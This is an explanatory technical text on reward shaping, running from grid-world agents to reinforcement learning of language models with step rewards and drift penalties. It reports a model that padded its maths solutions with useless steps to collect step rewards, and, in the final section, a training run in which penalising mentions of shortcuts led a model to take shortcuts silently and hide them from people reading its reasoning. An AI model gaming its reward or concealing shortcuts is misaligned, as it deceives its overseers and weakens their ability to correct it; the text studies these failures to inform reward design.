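An internal reward that makes up for one agent's limits may not suit another agent, or the same agent once it improves. This is the main drawback of giving up policy invariance. The best reward for the fishing agent changed with its lifetime and exploration rate, although the penalty for model error worked in both the Dark Room and Windy. The most detailed evidence comes from another grid world, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat.

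### A penalty for thirst

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an agent on a 6-by-6 grid with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. The designer's objective reward is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A meal prevents hunger for one step, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. It therefore has to go back and forth between food and water, although drinking earns no objective reward.

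The agent used Q-learning for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

Many rewards did better than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of them gave a hungry agent less when it was also thirsty. The best thirst penalty was 0.04, and only values in a narrow range around it helped. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then neglected to eat.

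A potential could also encourage drinking. If every state without thirst had a potential of 0.4, the agent would earn about 0.4 when it drank and lose 0.4 when it became thirsty again. The search couldn't find such a reward because the four numbers it set depend only on the agent's present condition, while a potential-based reward also depends on the condition one step earlier.

### The same rewards with other learners

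In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used this world to test whether a reward that suits one learner also suits others. They divided the agent's life into episodes of 200 steps and scored each reward by the total number of steps without hunger during training. They first ran Q-learning with 5,196 rewards, for 2,000 episodes each, and changed only the discount factor or the learning rate. Each score is an average over ten runs.

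They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Learners compared | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

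Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another with a discount of 0.99, it also does so with a discount of 0.8 about 53 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since a learner tested twice with ten runs per reward wouldn't reproduce its own ranking exactly. But a large difference remained when Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme case 1,000 times with each discount. The reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Out of 400,000 steps, the agent averaged about 94,000 without hunger with a discount of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

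The comparison of algorithms tested 107 expert-written rewards with Q-learning, PPO, A2C (a relative of PPO) and DDQN (Q-learning with neural networks). One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap shrank, as expected for a case picked because it was extreme, but remained significant. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective reward.

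These experiments used only constant potentials in one small world. A potential's effect on learning would probably vary between learners too, since it depends on their starting values. A potential that helps one learner can be useless or even harmful to another's learning, but it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

### How experts choose rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To watch this process, they gave 30 people trained in the field, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hungry and thirsty agent. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid. All the available algorithms could learn from the objective reward, but 97 per cent of the participants changed it.

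A good reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as the designer's, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst. The participant assigned rewards of 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

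A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty. It reaches the food before it gets thirsty on 39 per cent of its trips and then eats about ten meals, for an average of about four meals per trip. Each meal earns 0.7 more than standing at the water, so the meals add about 2.7. But it also walks about six steps per trip while thirsty, each earning 1.3 less than standing at the water, for a loss of about 8. With the best reward from 2009, the same trip would gain about 2 from meals and lose only about 0.25 from thirst.

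Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the conditions by how good each one was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, which the bicycle's designers had also overlooked.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of the participants they could assess overfitted their reward to one learner. Each of these participants had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better, with at least one of three standard algorithms, than the one they submitted. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of rankings, because the test didn't use the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It therefore can't distinguish a reward that suited only those settings from one that was simply bad.

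Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to state the problem and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. These are Sorg's objective and internal rewards. The designer can then change the internal reward whenever the algorithm changes and still judge every version by the objective reward.

### When the agent improves

The corridor from the first section shows how a reward that helps a limited agent can harm a better one. Starting on square 2 with the objective reward, the robot earns 0.2 with a planning tree of depth two and 0.81 with depth three. Suppose the designer adds an internal reward of 0.3 for every arrival on square 4. At depth two, the robot now values going right at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and going left at 0.2, so it goes right and continues to the goal.

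At depth three, the robot also reaches square 4, but there it compares two plans. Stepping into the goal earns 1. Stepping back to square 3, returning to square 4 and then entering the goal earns 0.27 + 0.81 = 1.08. The robot steps back, returns, and makes the same comparison again, so it never reaches the goal. The reward raises the weaker planner's return from 0.2 to 0.81 and lowers the stronger planner's from 0.81 to zero.

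With a potential of 1/3 on square 4 and zero elsewhere, the robot still gets 0.3 for arriving at square 4, but it loses 1/3 when it leaves. At depth two, it still goes right from square 2. At depth three, it would earn 0.67 by entering the goal from square 4 and 0.48 by taking the detour, so it enters the goal. The potential will not make the detour worthwhile at any depth.

Some policy-changing rewards don't do such harm. For example, the penalty of −1 on square 1 made no difference to the deeper planner. But to predict which rewards will stay harmless, a designer has to work out what a better agent would do with them, which may be as hard as solving the task.

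Most of the case for this harm rests on argument. The arithmetic for the fishing agent suggests that a longer-lived agent would lose much of its return if given a reward fitted to a short life, but Sorg didn't run that agent. The change of discount in the Hungry-Thirsty experiments comes closest to a direct test. An agent with a discount of 0.99 takes better account of distant food than one with 0.8, yet it did far worse with the same reward. But a higher discount can also make learning harder, so this isn't a clean test of how the reward affects a better agent.

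### Rewards that follow the learner

One way to deal with a changing agent is to keep changing its reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced PGRD, an algorithm that does this during the agent's life. Extended versions of PGRD tuned the rewards in the marble maze and Othello.

The agent's planner turns the internal reward into a score for each action, and the agent chooses at random, favouring actions with higher scores. A small change to the reward therefore changes the probability of each action slightly. After every step, PGRD makes two updates:

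z ← βz + ∇_θ μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α r z

Here θ is the list of numbers that define the internal reward, μ(a) is the probability of the action the agent just took, and r is the objective reward that followed. The expression ∇_θ μ(a) / μ(a) gives the direction in which changing θ most increases the probability of that action. PGRD keeps a fading record of these directions in z, and β sets how quickly the record fades. When the agent earns objective reward, PGRD moves θ in the recorded direction, which makes the agent's recent choices more likely.

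To find this direction, PGRD works out how θ affects the planner's scores by following the best branch after each action. For a robot on square 2 with a tree of depth two, raising the reward for square 4 by 1 raises the score for stepping right by 0.9, as long as the best branch after that step ends on square 4. With no planning, the score is the reward, and PGRD becomes an ordinary method for learning a policy.

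Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD on the bird in the three dead-end corridors, with a worm it could see and a correct model that it learned as it went. The reward started as the objective reward. Averaged over 130 runs, adjusting it made the bird eat more at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6, where the worm was always within the bird's planning range, adjusting the reward made no difference. When the reward had a separate number for each observation and action, birds at every depth approached the best possible rate of eating. With a compact reward based on recency, birds with depths of 3 to 5 approached that rate faster, but birds with smaller depths never did.

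Since PGRD learns from the agent's current behaviour, it could in principle remove a reward that has stopped being useful. But it changes the reward in small steps and usually settles on a local optimum, a reward that no small change improves. It would also learn little from the robot pacing between squares 3 and 4, because the robot earns no objective reward there.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended this approach to agents that learn a policy with a neural network. A second network computes an internal reward, which the agent adds to the objective reward. In each round, the policy's parameters θ first move to θ′, in the direction that increases the combined return. The reward network's parameters η then move in the direction that increases the objective return J_E alone. The chain rule gives this direction:

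∇_η J_E = ∇_θ′ J_E × ∇_η θ′

The first factor measures how a change to the updated policy would affect the objective return, and the second measures how a different internal reward would have changed the policy update. If making an action more likely raises the objective return, the network learns to increase the internal reward that follows it. This calculation covers only the next policy update, whereas Zheng and colleagues' 2019 method accounts for the rest of the agent's lifetime.

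Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. It beat the same agent without an internal reward in all 15, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. They then tested five simulated robots that received their objective reward only every 20 steps. The internal reward helped four of them but made the four-legged "Ant" worse. When the policies were trained on the internal reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better.

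### Tuning the agent first

Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 24 settings of their method for each Atari game but left the ordinary agent at its default settings. A designer could reply that tuning the ordinary agent might have achieved as much. More generally, if an internal reward only makes up for an agent's limits, it may be better to work on removing those limits.

The Hungry-Thirsty experiment from 2009 partly addresses this, because Singh and colleagues chose the best learning rate and exploration rate separately for each reward, and the reward with a thirst penalty still performed best. Booth and colleagues add that the best reward and the best values for the other settings depend on each other, so they recommend searching for both together instead of settling either one first.

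The reply is stronger for computing time, since a planner that doesn't have to search for a reward can look further ahead. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) tested this by giving two kinds of agent the same computing time per decision. One spent all of it planning with the objective reward. The other used a shallower or sparser search and spent the remaining time improving its internal reward.

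In a small foraging world, searching for a reward was better than planning deeper when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning did better, and at depth 11 the ordinary planner was already optimal. Bratman and colleagues then tried larger tasks with planners that sample paths. The taxi in the table must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place.

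| Task | Planner's model | When reward search won |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging with pits | Correct, given in advance | Below about 8 ms |
| Foraging with pits | Learned | At every time tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Wrong, given in advance | Below about 2 ms |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Wrong, learned | At every time tested |
| Taxi | Given in advance | Below about 4 ms |
| Taxi | Learned | Reward search did poorly |

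When the foraging agents had to learn their models, more computing time didn't remove the advantage of reward search, partly because the internal rewards made the agents explore. The last row shows that choosing rewards is harder when the agent changes. In the taxi task, the program that chose the rewards did well when the planner stayed the same, but not when the planner was learning a model. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the program chose poorly because the planner was changing.

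They also ran the test in Othello, on 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 boards. With a depth of 25 and 500 paths, reward search nearly doubled the computing time per move. For the same time per move, it still won more often than ordinary planning with greater depth or more paths. But the comparison favours reward search, because its agent learned from up to 30,000 games and the ordinary planner learned from none. A planner that used the games to learn a leaf score, as in Sorg's Othello experiment, would be a fairer opponent.

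### Reward code from language models

Language models can now do some of the trial and error in designing rewards. Eureka, a system published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, used a language model to write reward functions as code. It tested hundreds of candidates in simulation, and the results guided the next versions.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong with such code. In their main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task, and an agent then trained on that reward with PPO. In one version, the model wrote the code once. In another, it revised the code up to three times after short training runs, using a list of common mistakes and a warning when the results suggested one of them. The table gives percentage success rates for four MiniGrid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

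| Task | No shaping | Code written once | Revised code | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The code helped a great deal in tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key, but the agent did best without it in LavaGap and FourRooms. In DoorKey, differences between the functions the model wrote accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent.

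One of the two most common mistakes was to reward the agent too much before it finished the task. In DoorKey, one reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. The other mistake was to misunderstand the environment's code, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions, but this disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the interface.

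Whether the revisions themselves help is less clear. When the model received only the success rate and average reward before revising, success in KeyCorridor fell from 86.7 to 11.5 per cent. Adding the general list of mistakes, but no warnings about the particular run, raised it to 70.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues then gave the same list and interface description to models that wrote the code only once. Across three language models and two tasks, revision had no advantage that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

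The warnings can also mislead. One flagged possible reward hacking when the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, which can also happen early in training. When Wang and colleagues removed this warning, KeyCorridor success rose from 71 to 100 per cent in a small test with three runs per version.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this code isn't guaranteed to be policy-invariant. The revision process also fits each reward to short runs of one algorithm, much as the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study did by hand. Wang and colleagues trained every agent with PPO, so their results don't show whether the rewards would work with another learner.

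### Language models as a source of potentials

A designer can limit the damage by asking the model for a potential instead of a reward. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose that a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. With g as the current subgoal, the shaping reward is

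F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where Φ is the score multiplied by a constant. They argue that even badly wrong scores leave the optimal policies unchanged, and confirm this in an environment with three states and four sets of potentials.

The formula's terms don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the score for "pick up the key" reaches 1, and the next subgoal, "unlock the door", starts at 0. The agent has earned about 1 for getting the key, but its next shaping reward subtracts the new subgoal's score of 0, so it keeps the bonus. If it could drop the key and receive the same subgoal again, it might earn the bonus repeatedly. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation. The three-state check couldn't reveal this problem because its subgoal never changes.

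Hounwanou and colleagues haven't yet shown that the scores help an agent learn. Scoring every step with their language model would have taken weeks on their hardware, so they switched the shaping off in their only training experiment.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, reduce this cost by training a small network to produce the potential. A model that can interpret images sees pairs of pictures from the agent's experience, with a description of the goal, and judges which picture is closer to it. The network learns a score r for each picture that makes these judgements likely, where the probability of preferring picture i to picture j is

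e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

Müller and Kudenko map the score to a range from 0 to 1 and multiply it by 0.9 to get the potential, which they set to zero at terminal states. Reaching the goal earns an objective reward of 1, so the total reward for that final step is at least 0.1. When the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards for all the agent's stored experience to avoid mixing old and new potentials.

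The earlier system RL-VLM-F uses a similar network's output directly as the reward, so wrong judgements can change what the agent aims for. Müller and Kudenko argue that wrong judgements in a potential only reduce the gain in learning speed, which lets them use smaller and cheaper models. They report faster learning on simulated robot-arm tasks even with imperfect judgements. But they are too optimistic about agents with limited training, since some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's SimpleCrossing runs failed completely even with a potential based on exact distances.

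## Language models trained with step rewards and drift penalties

When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, some reward the model for each step of its reasoning. These step rewards can be potential-based. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, which deliberately changes the optimal policy.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

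A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* sets out the standard formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added, so transitions are deterministic. The run ends when the model writes an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. Because every run is finite, developers usually set the discount factor to 1.

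For a maths problem, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes such rule-based rewards from rewards that a trained model computes. An outcome reward model predicts whether a finished solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so the language model gets feedback before it reaches an answer.

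A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and human labels are expensive. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method. A language model completed each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This test is lenient, because a model with a 30 per cent chance of success from some point will succeed at least once in eight attempts 94 per cent of the time. A step that adds nothing also passes if it does no harm.

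### Solutions full of useless steps

Gao and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and the process reward model could add up to 1 for each step. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, when it always chose its most likely next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy (per cent) |
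|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and outcome model | 30.6 |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answers and capped step scores | 30.3 |
| Correct answers and step differences | 30.7 |
| Correct answers and capped step differences | 31.4 |

The outcome model made no difference, presumably because it only estimates something the training program can check. The step scores sharply reduced accuracy, which was 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training questions and fell further with more training.

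The model had learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it answered a question about a number sequence with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It kept adding steps until they consisted of a single word or an emoji. These late steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but 42 steps at 0.12 add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. The total return was 146, about 29 times that reward.

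A text only grows, so it can't return to an earlier state, but padding has the same effect as the bicycle's circles. Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies on artificially padded solutions: a fixed penalty per step, and dividing each step's score by the number of steps. With either remedy, a padded solution could still score higher than the original.

### Rewarding the difference between steps

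Their own remedy was to reward the difference between consecutive step scores. If r_k is the score of step k, the model receives r_k − r_{k+1} for each step except the last two. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The step rewards then add up to r₁, the score of the first step, however long the solution is.

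This is potential-based advice about actions, where the potential of a state and step is minus the step's score. The sum of the shaping rewards telescopes to a term that depends on the first action, as with the hint about stepping right in the corridor. The reward is therefore bounded but not policy-invariant. A first step that scores 0.5 higher makes up for a loss of up to 10 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

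PPO credits a step only with the rewards that come after it. Gao and colleagues show that the rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k plus the reward for the answer. The last step gets only the reward for the answer. A model that is ready to finish can therefore gain up to 1 in credit by first writing another high-scoring step. The solution's total reward doesn't rise, because the extra score is subtracted from the reward for the previous step, but PPO doesn't include that subtraction in the extra step's credit.

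Capping the scores removes this incentive. Gao and colleagues subtract a threshold from each score and replace any positive result with zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps are penalized. Combining the cap with differences clearly prevents the damage, but the step scores add little. The combination had the best accuracy in the table, but by less than one point over rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, it changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points relative to that baseline. When the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

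### A helper's chance of success as a potential

A potential over states avoids the leftover first step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) measure a step by how much it improves the chances of a second language model, the prover, which takes over and finishes the solution. Let V^μ(s) be the probability that a fixed prover μ reaches the right answer from the partial solution s. The advantage of step a is

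A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

where Q^μ(s, a) is the prover's chance of success after the step. Adding a to s always produces the same text s′, and no reward comes in between, so Q^μ(s, a) = V^μ(s′). The advantage is therefore

A^μ(s, a) = V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = V^μ and γ = 1. In an environment with chance, the two would agree only on average.

Suppose the prover solves a problem 40 per cent of the time from the prompt alone and 70 per cent of the time after a good first step. That step earns 0.3. If the model then restates the question, the prover's chance stays at 70 per cent and the restatement earns nothing. A mistake that cuts the chance to 20 per cent costs 0.5. Over a solution of T steps, the rewards telescope to

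V^μ(s_T) − V^μ(s₀)

### Where the text ends

The prompt s₀ is the same for every response, so V^μ(s₀) can't affect which response is best, but the potential of the finished response, s_T, can.

As in the corridor, the optimal policy stays the same if the designer sets the final potential to zero, here for every finished response, including those that hit the length limit. Under the definition above, however, a finished response has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a weight of α on the step rewards, the total reward is

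(1 + α) × correct − αV^μ(s₀)

The best response is still a correct one, but correctness now counts for more relative to any other term in the objective, such as a drift penalty.

The optimum can change when a trained model estimates the final value. With α = 5, and before subtracting the constant, a correct answer with an estimated value of 0.5 earns 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, while a wrong answer with an estimated value of 0.9 earns 0 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.5.

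In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains a small network to supply an extra reward for a response y to a prompt x, and constrains that reward to be close to a sum of potential differences over tokens. Chu claims policy invariance, arguing that the sum doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the response, which the policy chooses. Without discounting, the sum is φ(x, y) − φ(x), and nothing sets φ(x, y) to zero, so the sum can differ between responses.

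A designer can write any reward for a whole response in potential-based form by giving unfinished text a potential of zero and the finished response a potential equal to the reward. The form alone therefore doesn't guarantee policy invariance. Chu also trains the network to help tell preferred responses from rejected ones. A policy-invariant reward couldn't do this, because it would add the same number to both.

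The method may still be useful. Chu reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.4 per cent on MATH when trained with it, compared with 44.5 per cent when trained with the same algorithm without it. The method also improved scores on three tests of conversation and following instructions. If these gains hold up, they probably come from the extra network correcting the original reward, which changes the objective the model is trained on.

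### Why strict invariance offers little here

Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee but removes most of the benefit of shaping. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* finds that nearly all methods for language models score each token by the complete return that follows it. Shaping shifts this return by −Φ(s) whichever token comes next, so it doesn't change the average training update. The potential can then help only by making the update less noisy, as a critic does.

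When GRPO, a popular algorithm, scores whole responses, adding a constant such as −Φ(s₀) has no effect, because GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score. A potential could still help an algorithm that learns from shorter stretches of text, as Q-learning does from single steps, but the survey finds few such methods for language models.

Setlur and colleagues get an effect because they don't let the rewards telescope. They credit each step with its own advantage and ignore the advantages of later steps. The training update for a step depends on

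Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is the chance that the model in training, π, goes on to answer correctly. Suppose the prover's chance is currently 0.3. One step would give the model a 90 per cent chance of success and leave the prover's at 0.3. Another would give the model 80 per cent and the prover 60 per cent. With α = 3, the first step scores 0.9 and the second 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so training favours the step that is worse for the model. Setlur and colleagues found that an α of 5 worked best for their smaller model and 3 for the larger one. Their rewards have the form of potential differences, but the way they use them can change what the model learns to do.

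### A helper of middling ability

Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Compared with training on outcomes alone, the step rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled step rewards had gained 1 to 2 per cent. The Gemma results were among the first large gains from step rewards in reinforcement learning, although the models were small even for 2024.

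The gain depends on the prover. A very weak prover fails whichever step the model takes, and a very strong one succeeds regardless, so the advantages are close to zero in both cases. Using the model itself as the prover doesn't help, because the update is equivalent to training on outcomes alone.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that make K attempts and keep the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If a single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time after one step and 20 per cent after another, four attempts raise those chances to 34 and 59 per cent, and the gap widens from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97 and nearly 100 per cent, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. When Setlur and colleagues used the advantages to guide a search for solutions, four attempts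 worked best.

In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models being trained, even though each soon became better at the task than its prover. A prover is useful when it distinguishes good steps from bad ones, which doesn't require it to be better at solving the problem. But when the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

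### A penalty for unfamiliar text

For a maths problem, a program can check the answer. For most requests, such as a letter or a piece of advice, it can't, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The language model then maximises the reward model's score R(x, y) minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the version of itself from before this stage of training:

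E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that the policy π generates. It is zero when π and the reference model π_ref give every response the same probability, and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely generate. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

For each prompt, the optimal policy is

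π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for R, and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π = π*.

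The drift penalty is meant to change the optimal policy, which would otherwise always give the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps some of the reference model's variety, multiplying that model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. Unlike an ordinary reward, the penalty depends on the probabilities of the model being trained.

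### When the written reward is wrong

Sorg's analysis of internal rewards assumes that the objective reward is right and that the agent is limited. In language model training, the main limitation is the reward model. It was trained on comparisons between ordinary responses, so it is most reliable on similar text. Optimizing for high scores can lead the language model to produce unfamiliar text, where some of the highest scores are mistakes.

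Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes a good one 30 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 70 per cent of the time. About once in a million times, it writes nonsense that the reward model happens to overrate. The scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 2, while the true qualities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

| β | Good | Mediocre | Nonsense | Average true quality |
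|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 3% | 16% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero can't correct the mistake, because nonsense remains the best response under the written reward. A potential that sped up learning might only lead the model to the nonsense sooner. The drift penalty keeps the language model near text that the reward model can score reliably, much as the foraging bird's penalty for model error kept the bird out of the room where its predictions failed.

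The penalty is crude because it measures how unfamiliar a response is, not how bad it is. If the third response were a good solution that deserved its score of 2, the penalty would suppress it just as strongly. The penalty also does little to correct the reward model's mistakes on familiar text. If the reference model often flatters the user and the reward model overrates flattery, the optimal policy will flatter more than the reference model does. To choose β, developers also need some measure of true quality besides the reward model, such as fresh human ratings.

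The drift penalty also does not stop a model from exploiting a reward that grows without limit. Gao and colleagues used a β of 0.1 throughout, and their model still padded its solutions. A useless step that scores 0.9 is worth adding if the reference model would write it at least about once in 8,000 times, since 0.1 × log 8,000 is about 0.9. Even an unlikely step can therefore be worth adding, and the model can keep adding more.

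The case for a drift penalty is weaker when the reward is reliable. In the same experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e⁵⁰. The penalty barely changes this optimum, although it may still stabilize training.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Penalising a model directly for exploiting its reward can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's solutions, accidentally also applied to the reasoning it wrote before answering. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end.

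Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

For example, suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but taking it without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty changes the optimal policy, as its designer intended, but the new optimum is to take the shortcut and not mention it.

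The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, since that might have happened with training anyway. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If it did, developers who read that reasoning to find flaws in the reward would miss the shortcuts they most need to correct.
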